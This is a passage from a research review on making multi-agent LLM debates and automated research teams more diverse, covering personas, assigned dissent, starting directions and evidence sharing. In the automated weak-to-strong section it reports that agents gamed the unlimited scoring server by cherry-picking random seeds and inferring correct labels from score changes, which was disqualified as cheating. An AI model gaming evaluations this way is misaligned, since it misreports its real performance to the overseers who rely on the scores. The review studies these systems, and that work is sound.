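A designer can also change how an agent treats its peers without changing its character. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had agents debate 50 survey questions about politics and society that have no agreed right answer. Each team consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, related OpenAI models, or models from three developers.

Each agent first gave its own answer. Before every reply, it then received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to attack weak points, or no instruction about tone. The hostile version warned that "premature consensus is a failure". With each reply, the agent also reported how far it agreed with its peer and what it now thought about the original question. For pairs of Terra copies, the reported agreement was:

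| Instruction | Strongly agree | Leaning agree | Leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 92.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| None | 87.3% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Hostile | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |

The hostile instruction cut strong agreement from 87% to 17%, but the copies didn't disagree more often. They still agreed with their peer, but with reservations. In pairs of models from different developers, the same instruction raised the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement from 21% to 44%. Overall, only 9 of 7,797 replies strongly disagreed.

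These reports mostly match what the agents wrote. Gemini 3.8 Flash read samples of the replies without seeing the reported labels or the instructions, and chose the same label 82% to 92% of the time.

Agents rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. Across all the teams, between 92.2% and 96.6% of their final choices matched their first ones. Pairs of Terra copies kept their choice about 95% of the time, but two copies that start with the same answer have little reason to change it. Even with no instruction about tone, 87% of their replies reported strong agreement.

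The agents could change their minds. In 16 of 667 sampled replies between Terra copies, one agent strongly agreed with a peer that had just leaned against its position, and it also switched its choice in every one of those cases where the choices could be compared. In an example from a mixed pair, Terra had said that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Its reasoning hadn't considered that, in a survey, this answer could look like avoiding the question of whether same-sex relationships are acceptable. Its peer pointed this out, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable" as a result.

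Qian also tested whether stronger opposition would produce more of these changes. In 300 exchanges between models from different developers, Qian privately instructed one agent to argue against its peer's central conclusion. The peer leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26% in the original debates, but changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%, or about four more changes per 300 exchanges.

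An instructed opponent can make an agent less attached to its reasons without changing its answer. When one model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, it gave an average of 6.76 after reading neutral filler and 5.54 after reading the forced argument. In the original debates, its average fell only to 6.26. Another model, Inkling, barely lowered its rating in either case.

The agents weren't necessarily wrong to stand firm, since the questions have no right answers and their opponents had been told to disagree. An agent that gave in to every such argument would be worse. But the results suggest that telling copies to disagree adds little that could change a conclusion. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools instead, although the study didn't test that.

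### Different values, similar choices

On a policy question, people may disagree because they want different things, so assigning values might work better than assigning a tone. Sela (2026) tried this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council. Three agents each argue for one policy option, criticise the other two and answer criticisms. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options according to their assigned values, such as security, tolerance of risk or simplicity. They don't see one another's rankings.

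Sela ran the council on two questions, first with Mistral-7B playing every part and then with seven different models of similar size. One question was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with protecting children. The other was whether a city should respond to high housing costs with rent control, looser building rules or public housing. The reported concentration scores work out to these averages:

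| Question | Votes for the leading option, one model | Votes for the leading option, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |

With seven votes and three options, the leading option always gets at least three votes, so 3.4 is close to an even split. On housing, the copies of Mistral chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. The mixed councils chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and looser building rules in 3, with 5 ties. On child welfare, an intensive support programme won all 25 runs with copies of one model and 32 of 35 runs with seven models. The programme offered families more resources than the alternatives, so the agreement may be reasonable.

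Sela concludes that different models preserve disagreement in a way that prompts alone can't, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The study has no council without assigned values, so we can't tell how much the values changed the copies' choices. It also tested copies of only one model, Mistral, which may be particularly bad at playing a part. Claude Sonnet 4 scored how well each agent's reasoning in the mixed council followed from its assigned value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral, which played the pragmatist, came last on child welfare with 0.59 and second to last on housing with 0.63.

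The role assignments also favored the mixed council. Before the experiment, Sela tested which models used each value's vocabulary most often and assigned the roles accordingly. Three of the seven evaluators had the same value, security, but behaved differently. Gemma2-9B kept to it closely and scored about 0.97 on child welfare, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored about 0.59 and often drifted into arguments about performance. Some of the extra disagreement therefore came from models that didn't stick to their values.

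A spread of votes also doesn't mean that the group has more knowledge than a single copy. Seven agents voting at random would disagree often. For pairs of values that ought to conflict, Sela counted how often both agents reasoned faithfully from their own value, whether or not they disagreed. They did so in 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

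Human groups have the same problem when they appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority position with groups in which a devil's advocate argued for the same position. The researchers also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate. Some didn't know her real opinion, some knew that she agreed with the position she was defending, and some knew that she didn't.

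The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did, even the one who was known to agree with her assigned position. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

One reason for this may be that sincere dissent is itself evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a group is 70% confident in its answer, and an independent member would disagree 40% of the time if the answer were wrong and 10% of the time if it were right. When that member disagrees, the group's confidence should fall to 37%, even before it hears any arguments. But a devil's advocate disagrees whether the answer is right or wrong, so the group should stay at 70% unless the advocate's arguments justify a change.

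The same reasoning applies to copies with assigned sides. A designer could hide the assignment, as Qian did, but then the other agents may treat the disagreement as evidence when it isn't. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Nemeth and colleagues measured the solutions people came up with, while Qian measured changes in agents' answers. An instructed opponent might prompt an agent to think of a new idea without changing its vote, and Qian's main measures would largely miss that.

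### What the author of a persona can add

The earlier limit on what copies can add extends easily to personas. If P stands for the personas and the other letters mean the same as before, then

I(Z; Y | X) ≤ I(θ; Y | X) + I(P; Y | X, θ)

The last term is the information about the right answer that the personas contain and the model lacks. It is zero if the designer writes "doctor", "lawyer" and "engineer" before seeing the question. It can be positive if the designer writes a persona such as "a plumber who found lead pipes in this building", but then the useful part is the fact about the pipes, which would help a copy with no persona just as much.

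A designer can also leave out a view by accident. For a debate about limiting rent increases, the obvious personas are a tenant, a landlord and an economist. None of them represents people who would like to move to the city but can't find a flat. The designer could add a fourth persona, but only after thinking of those people, and identifying the missing view is much of the useful work. The designer also has to repeat that work for every new topic, because a landlord persona written for the rent debate would bring no special perspective to one about fishing quotas.

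A designer who gives personas a position as well as a perspective partly decides the vote. A panel with three opponents of a rent limit and two supporters will vote against it unless an agent breaks character. The AI Council had a milder version, since three of its seven evaluators valued security. Sela also tried giving more weight to agents whose reasoning fitted their assigned values. This changed the winning option in 19 of 35 housing runs, so the result depended heavily on how well each model followed its persona.

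Personas also tend to become caricatures. A short description such as "skeptical economist" doesn't include the experience that made a particular economist skeptical, so the model fills the gap with what such people typically say. This may have happened in the AI Council, where the models that used more of a value's typical vocabulary in the preliminary test tended to reason less faithfully from that value later, with correlations of −0.83 on child welfare and −0.94 on housing. Mistral, for example, had the highest vocabulary score of the models in their assigned roles and some of the weakest reasoning. These correlations cover only five values, so they are suggestive at best.

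A model may play a persona convincingly without changing its judgment. If a persona changed a copy's priors, it should also change some of the copy's first answers. Ferreira and colleagues' more varied teams showed no such effect, and Qian's hostile copies still sided with their peers. Patel had asked for agents that differ the way scientists with different prejudices do, and a scientist's prejudice affects which results she believes as well as how she talks about them.

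### The best case for personas

Personas are easy to write, and they probably work best when they describe a method instead of a character or a conclusion to defend. Yang and colleagues suggest personas that lead to different valid ways of solving a problem, such as algebra and geometry. Two copies that get the same answer by different methods are somewhat more likely to be right than two that repeat the same algebra, because a mistake in one method is less likely to appear in the other. If their answers differ, the copies can compare the two solutions to look for the mistake.

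Instructed criticism can also improve the reasons for an answer that was already right. In one of Qian's debates, Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's statement that higher education is a fundamental human right, and argued that equal access was easier to defend. Inkling accepted the correction and rewrote its position. This revision would be useful in a report or policy memo, but a count of changed answers would not include it.

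Whether a copy believes its own argument matters less when the aim is to collect objections than when it is to settle a question by vote. A copy playing a landlord may mention repair costs that a neutral copy would have skipped, and a reader can check whether those costs are real. A copy without a persona can then give the verdict, as with assigned priors. A fair test would compare this method with a single copy that lists the objections of tenants, landlords and newcomers itself, as with the outlooks chosen by dice.

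## Loose starting directions and self-chosen perspectives

A designer can also give each copy a place to start and let it work out its own view. This takes less writing than a persona and doesn't fix any copy's conclusion in advance. In a research experiment from April 2026, a team of copies with different vague directions did much better than a team with none. A follow-up with more runs found no benefit from different starting ideas, though those ideas were far more detailed. In debates, giving each copy a different way to solve the problem has mostly produced small gains.

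### Nine copies on one research problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that did research on their own. They studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well when the only labels come from a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

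The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (accuracy reached − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when it trains on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

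Each agent had an isolated workspace, where it could propose ideas, train models and run experiments in any order. It could submit predictions to a server any number of times and receive a PGR score. The agents also posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code that the others could reuse.

The researchers gave each agent in one team a different starting direction and gave the agents in another team none. The directions were short and deliberately vague. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, mentions two of them, using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) and reweighting the training data. Clark (2026) quotes another in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to use what it already knows without giving it labels.

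The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, using 800 hours of agents' work in total and costing about $18,000. According to Anthropic, the undirected team reached almost triple the human score, which would be a PGR of a little under 0.7.

Wen and colleagues also measured how widely each team searched. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, they computed the entropy of the families the agents were working on,

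H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of active agents in a family. If all nine agents are in one family, the entropy is zero. If they are in nine different families, it is 3.17 bits. With six agents on self-training, two on ensembles and one on distillation, it is 1.22 bits, about as varied as an even spread over 2.3 families.

The undirected team's entropy collapsed quickly as its agents converged on a few ideas, such as self-training. The directed team's entropy did not, even though its agents could read the same kind of forum and copy one another.

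### Reasons for caution

The agents were sharing research, not debating. They never had to agree on an answer or vote, and the server scored every idea. One agent's success was enough for the whole team, even if the other eight failed. Debating agents have no such server, so a copy with a good idea has to persuade the others.

People also chose the directions. Clark calls this the only meaningful human role in the research, which is a bit strong, since people also chose the problem and built the tests. But the experiment doesn't show that copies can spread out by themselves. The best evidence on that is the undirected team, which bunched together.

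With only one team per condition, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.97 and 0.7 was luck. Wen and colleagues computed the uncertainty bands around the entropy by resampling agents within each team, so the bands are little help in estimating how much results vary between teams. A second undirected team might have converged on a better idea.

The problem itself may have favored a wide search. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe worked in very different ways and scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One looked for a pattern in the strong model's activations that tracks the truth, and another trained first on the examples the weak model was most confident about. Sending agents in different directions helps when a problem has many good solutions and people have tried only a few.

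The scores are also somewhat inflated. Because the agents could submit without limit, some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the best result. Some also worked out the correct labels from changes in their score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

The results only partly carried over to new settings. The best method got a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, but another leading method got 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the team's most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best.

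### More runs and more detailed ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a related job. Each team looked for ways to train one bad behavior out of a small model, such as flattering users or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). The agents shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard.

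The jailbreak experiment compared three types of team, with seven runs of each. The first type got no human ideas. In the second, all five agents got the same idea from an experienced safety researcher, and in the third, each agent got a different idea. The average scores stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams without human ideas had a slightly higher average at the end.

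The different ideas widened the search at first. Entropy over eight families of method started at 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 bits with one. But the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits, the equivalent of about 1.3 equally used families.

This is better evidence than a comparison of two single teams, but it doesn't directly contradict the April result. The human ideas in the follow-up were full proposals, not vague hints. Chen and colleagues told each agent to implement its proposal faithfully, then improve it, and to switch if another approach was clearly better. The agents were also newer and had read the literature before they started.

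It may have been sensible for them to bunch together, because if one family of methods works best against jailbreaks, a team that can see every score should move to it. Chen and colleagues report more generally that variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and conclude that the two don't correlate. That comparison is weak, because they plot the best score so far, which can't fall, whatever happens to variety.

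The agents strongly favored particular approaches. In 98% of the methods against flattery, the model learned from its own non-flattering answers, an approach from a well-known 2023 paper. Of the methods against power-seeking, 95% used preference training.

Independent reruns of this sort of research tend to converge too. In other work, teams of four to six Claude agents worked on several research tasks, and fresh teams repeated some of them. On one task, both the original team and the new one found their test too easy and built harder ones. On another, both teams separately found the same odd piece of evidence, the share of a testing tool's code that Claude had written, even though the new team ran on a different Claude model. New random draws evidently do little to change which strategies a team ends up with.

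### One direction at three levels of detail

To see what a direction leaves to the copy, go back to the debate about limiting rent increases. A designer wants one copy to think about the supply of flats, and could write any of these:

| Direction | What it fixes | What the copy still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Vacancies." | The topic | Which question to ask about vacancies, what evidence to use, and what it means for the limit |
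| "Find out how a limit would affect people looking for a flat in the city." | The topic, the question and whose situation to examine | What evidence to use, over what period, and what it means for the limit |
| "Take three cities that limited rents. Count the flats advertised in each for five years before and five years after. Do the same for three similar cities without a limit. Report the difference, and say how many flats owners sold or turned into holiday lets." | Nearly everything about the method | Which cities to pick, how to handle gaps in the data, and what the result means for the limit |

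The single word leaves the most room for interpretation. One copy might look at how quickly flats are rented, and another at second homes that stand empty. But if nine copies got the same word, most would probably interpret it in the same obvious way, so this method makes copies differ reliably only if each gets a different word.

The full brief makes a copy do something it might never have chosen, but the copy also inherits any mistake in the brief. Suppose all three cities exempted new buildings from the limit. The before-and-after count would then be weak evidence about a limit that covers every flat. A copy with only the one-sentence direction could notice this and look for better evidence, while a copy following the brief would keep counting.

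None of the three directions specifies a conclusion. If the designer added "argue that the limit will reduce supply" to any of them, the copy would have an assigned position, which causes problems in a vote.

Wen and colleagues preferred vague directions after finding that agents did much worse with a large pool of detailed research ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas clustered around self-training again, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. Other ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted time on them instead of following up early results. The researchers made this comparison during development and didn't repeat it at full scale.

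The comparison also changed two things at once, since people wrote the vague directions and Claude wrote the detailed ones. Nobody has tested vague directions written by Claude, which would matter most to a designer who doesn't want to choose the perspectives. If a model had only nine short directions to write, it might cover the obvious ones well enough, or it might produce nine variations on self-training.

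### Different reasoning methods

In debates, designers have mostly varied how agents solve a problem. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, drew on the psychological finding of mental set, in which people who have solved several problems one way tend to keep using it even when another way would be easier. The researchers argue that copies of a model get stuck as people do, and that personas don't help because the characters all reason alike.

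For maths, they gave three copies these methods:

1. Reason step by step towards the answer.
2. Name the general principle behind the problem, then apply it.
3. Write a Python program that computes the answer.

Each copy solves the problem with its own method, reads the others' full solutions, and answers again with the same method. The copies then vote. For comparison, the researchers also ran debates in which all three copies used one method, and votes among three answers without any debate. On 700 problems from school maths competitions, the results were:

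| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, step by step | 67.3% | 41.4% |
| Vote among three answers, step by step | 68.6% | 43.9% |
| Debate, all step by step | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Debate, all starting from principles | 66.0% | 43.7% |
| Debate, all writing programs | 67.1% | 46.4% |
| Debate, one copy per method | 71.1% | 45.7% |

The mixed debate solved four more problems than the best single-method debate with GPT-4o-mini and five fewer with Llama, so mixing methods hardly improved on the best single method. But a designer wouldn't know in advance which method is best. Programs, for example, worked best for Llama and rather poorly for GPT-4o-mini. The mixed debate came first or second with both models, so the best reason to use it is to avoid the risk of picking the wrong method.

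The comparison with voting is less fair, because the debate generated six answers and the vote used three. A later test by other researchers was less favorable. On a different set of 500 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% with this debate method, 70.2% with a single answer and 72.8% with a vote.

The researchers chose the reasoning methods themselves and could reuse them across questions, as long as the methods suited the subject. They dropped the Python method for graduate science questions, where there is often nothing to compute, and used a different set for questions about images.

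### Solution paths that the model proposes

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DynaDebate*, let the model choose the methods instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. One agent reads the problem and lists up to three feasible ways to solve it. Its instructions forbid near-duplicates and padding, so if it can think of only two good ways, it lists two.
2. A program assigns the paths to the debaters in turn. With three debaters and two paths, the first and third debater share one.
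3. Each debater solves the problem along its path. It then reads the others' solutions and looks for the exact step where one goes wrong.
4. If the debaters still disagree, another agent runs Python code or a web search and adds what it finds to the discussion. The final answer comes from a vote.

One problem in the DynaDebate paper asks how many different values 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take if you add parentheses. There are four: 121, 122, 126 and 144. In an ordinary debate, three copies began with answers of 2, 2 and 3, and all settled on 3 because none of them had found 122. In DynaDebate, the first agent proposed three approaches: drawing every grouping as a tree, building up the values of smaller expressions, and inspecting the order of operations. The copies answered 4, 3 and 2. After reading the others' work, the third copy switched to 4, which gave the right answer a majority, but the second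 copy's answer got worse, going from 3 to 2.

With three copies of Qwen3-8B and two rounds, the scores were:

| Test | One answer | Vote | Ordinary debate | DynaDebate | DynaDebate without paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 78.0% | 81.6% | 79.0% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME 2024) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME 2025) | 23.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
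| School maths (GSM8K) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 78.7% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 83.0% | 80.7% |

The last column is the most useful here because it shows the results with the assigned paths removed and everything else unchanged. The paths helped on all five tests, but the gain was two and a half points or less on three of them and only one problem in 30 on AIME 2024.

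The 20-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only six more problems solved, 11 against 5. Small changes to the debate moved the full method's score nearly as much. It solved 7 problems with four debaters instead of three, and 8 when the debate ran for a third round.

The paths didn't make the first answers more accurate. On MATH500, DynaDebate scored 81.4% after one round and ordinary debate 81.6%. That is still a better result than that of the persona teams of small models, which lost accuracy. The difference came in the second round, when DynaDebate rose to 83.8% and ordinary debate fell to 79.0%. This is what we'd expect if different solutions give copies something worth discussing. But the copies were also told to check each step and could get help from Python, and removing either of these lowered accuracy on this test nearly as much as removing the paths did, or more. Code alone doesn't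 explain the gain, since a single agent with Python scored only 77.2%.

Li and colleagues don't state how many answers their voting baseline used. Two rounds of DynaDebate took about 18,000 tokens per problem, enough for roughly 18 independent answers as long as those of ordinary debaters. With GPT-4o-mini, DynaDebate beat voting by less than one point on both MATH500 and MMLU. That model's voting score on school maths also looks wrong, because at 83% it is ten points below the score for a single answer.

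DynaDebate shows that a model can write the perspectives itself from one general instruction. But it has no equivalent of the dice in Gacha Decoding, so the model will tend to list the most obvious paths. That is probably fine for a maths problem, because the obvious methods are often the good ones, but on the rent question the model could leave out the same people every time.

### Choosing after seeing the others' approaches

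Sutskever suggested that agents should see one another's approaches and pick different ones. No experiment has tested this in a debate, but several results are relevant.

Agents that can see each other's work may still produce similar work. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that when agents speak in turn, the later ones often just improve the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. It proposes having every agent write an independent draft first. Chen and colleagues' agents could see every method on the leaderboard, and they also converged on similar methods. This made sense because the team was after the highest score, and improving a leading method is often the quickest way to get it.

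The shared forum may still have helped. With it, a team working on flattery closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% without it. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than those 6.2 percentage points.

A rule can force agents to try less obvious ideas. Chen and colleagues had another model rate how surprising each proposal was, given the existing literature, and let agents train only those rated above 60 out of 100. The winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. On the benchmarks, the new winner did better than the old one for flattery and about as well for power-seeking. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, the new winner was much safer than the old one on power-seeking, but on flattery it was worse than the old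 one and barely better than no training.

This filter compares proposals only with published work, so five agents could all pass it with the same unusual idea. For debate, the agents would instead plan one after another, and a program would send back any plan that repeats an earlier one. Training could also reward copies for being different, but a filter works without further training.

DynaDebate's list of paths already comes close to having the debaters choose in turn, because the model writes the second path with the first in its context and an instruction not to repeat it. Choosing in turn would add something only if the debaters learned from their work along the way, for example if one copy found that a promising method fails and the next could avoid it.

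However, later copies get worse approaches. Suppose three approaches have an 80%, 60% and 30% chance of giving the right answer, and their errors are independent. If each copy takes a different one, at least one copy is right 94% of the time. But two or more are right only 61% of the time, so a majority vote would usually do worse than one copy with the best approach.

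## Giving each copy different evidence

Copies of one model have a good reason to disagree if they have read different documents, used different tools or done different work. Each can report what it found, and the others can check it. But in tests since 2025, groups of copies often failed to mention facts that only one copy had, and most groups scored far below a single copy that had all the facts. Groups did much better when a program passed on the facts without the senders' opinions.

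### How evidence differs from a role

Suppose two copies have to judge whether a factory pump is about to fail. Both start with a prior of 20%, the failure rate for pumps of that age. One reads the vibration log and the other reads the temperature log, and each finds a warning sign that is three times as likely in a failing pump as in a sound one. The sign raises each copy's estimate from 20% (odds of 1:4) to 43% (odds of 3:4), so both answer that the pump is probably fine.

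Then they show each other the logs. If the two signs are independent once the pump's condition is fixed, the odds become

1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4

That is a 69% chance of failure, so both copies reverse their answer. Voting on their first answers would have produced a unanimous "fine", and averaging their probabilities would have left the estimate at 43%.

A copy playing a pessimist might also have predicted a failure, but its peer would have had nothing to check. The logs also give the group evidence that isn't in the model's weights.

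Copies can sometimes share probabilities instead of the evidence itself. A copy that hears "43%" and knows the shared prior can work out that its peer saw a warning sign that tripled the odds. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows when this stops working. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent gives a 50% chance of a match, whatever it saw. They already agree, as Aumann's theorem requires once they know each other's numbers, but they can't tell whether the right connector arrived. In a test built on such problems, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave all 60.

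### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task, which tests whether groups pool what their members know. All members share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favor a wrong option, and the best one becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that the group has to exchange information, because voting on or averaging its members' preferences isn't enough.

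Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models, called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also has one private fact:

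1. The river is just below the bridge to West City.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
4. A massive fire blocks the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill. But the agent that knows the river level has little reason to mention it until someone brings up the dam.

Li, Naito and Shirado gave three tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 copies:

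| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided facts averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored 98%.

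The agents could mostly use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, a program added everything each agent knew to its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%. Instructions alone helped less. On the three original tasks, telling agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%.

A more specific instruction worked better. For two rounds, each agent named one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summarized the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 scored 80% with this procedure on the 18 tasks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ordinary groups did unusually badly on those tasks. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark but only 17% on this sample, which was supposedly mostly random.

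An agent can also get the fact it needs by asking for it. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of service decisions and another had the error code to look up. With a tight limit on message length, the pair got all 100 cases right when the agent with the code asked first, but only 74 when the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the code. The advantage of asking disappeared when a program compressed the whole table into one short message.

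HiddenBench shows how badly groups can fail, but it probably overstates how often they would fail on ordinary documents. Its shared facts are designed to mislead, and 57 of its tasks were chosen because GPT-4.1 agents usually got them wrong when given only some of the facts and right when given all of them.

The strongest models do much better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

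### Passing on facts without opinions

In an ordinary debate, an agent's message contains the facts it relies on, its reasoning and its answer. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, removed the reasoning and the answer from what agents receive. Their program picked out the facts an agent had mentioned and, once per round, forwarded the original sentences to every agent that lacked them.

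On HiddenBench, seven open models, each run in groups of 16 copies, scored 6% to 16% with ordinary messages and 76% to 89% with the program. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each gained about 60 points. When the researchers added the senders' reasoning and answers back to the forwarded facts, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 88% to 44%.

Repetition explains part of the difference. Every agent has the shared facts, so in a group of 64 copies each shared fact would have reached a reader about 41 times in a round, while most private facts have only one holder. The senders' wording also did harm, because most sentences restating a fact came from agents that were then arguing for a wrong answer.

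The method matches messages against a list of the evidence, which is easy to supply for a benchmark but harder for real documents. It also has no way to check whether a fact is true, and a planted false sentence lowered accuracy. All the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so they may have been easier to mislead than usual.

A fact is not more useful just because only one agent has it. On HiddenBench the private facts are always the helpful ones, so Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, wrote 60 scenarios in which they could change who held each fact without changing its wording. A separate copy of the model then chose an answer from a short record of the discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, this copy was right 64.0% of the time when the record favored the rarest facts and 64.5% when the facts were selected at random. It also gave extra weight to facts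 labeled as coming from several agents. In scenarios like those in HiddenBench, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

### When only the judge lacks the evidence

Earlier experiments in which debaters argued before a judge also used private evidence, but both debaters had the same evidence and the judge didn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two copies of a model the same science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

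| Judge | No help | One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | Two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to maths, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every kind of task. It also clearly beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, but results against that baseline were mixed on the other tasks. Some of debate's success in these experiments therefore came from giving the judge quotations from the hidden article. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, had warned that access to a text is a limited kind of expertise.

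Later work found that debate can sometimes help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer, and adding a critic improved its verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that a critic will add little if it is a copy of the judge with the same information. The kind of judge may matter too, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people, but not weaker models, correct their mistakes.

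### Splitting documents that one copy could read

The best reason to divide documents among copies that could each be given all of them is that copies reading the same text tend to make the same mistake. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini that forecast real events from up to 20 documents per question. All three copies received the half that best matched the question's keywords, and a program dealt out the rest in turn, so that each remaining document went to only one copy.

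Each of the three copies wrote a forecast and an argument that cited its documents. Each then received the others' arguments and cited documents, but not their forecasts, and forecast again. The final forecast was the average.

In the researchers' model, an agent's error is a mixture of an error from the shared documents, with weight ρ, and one from its private documents, with weight 1 − ρ. If these errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two agents' errors is

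r = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

Sharing half the documents gives r = 0.5, so three copies count as 1.5 independent agents. With everything shared, they count as one.

The score below is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. These are the averages before a final adjustment for overconfidence:

| What the copies read and exchanged | 250 betting-market questions | 231 questions from FutureX |
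|---|---|---|
| Same documents; arguments and forecasts | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents; arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
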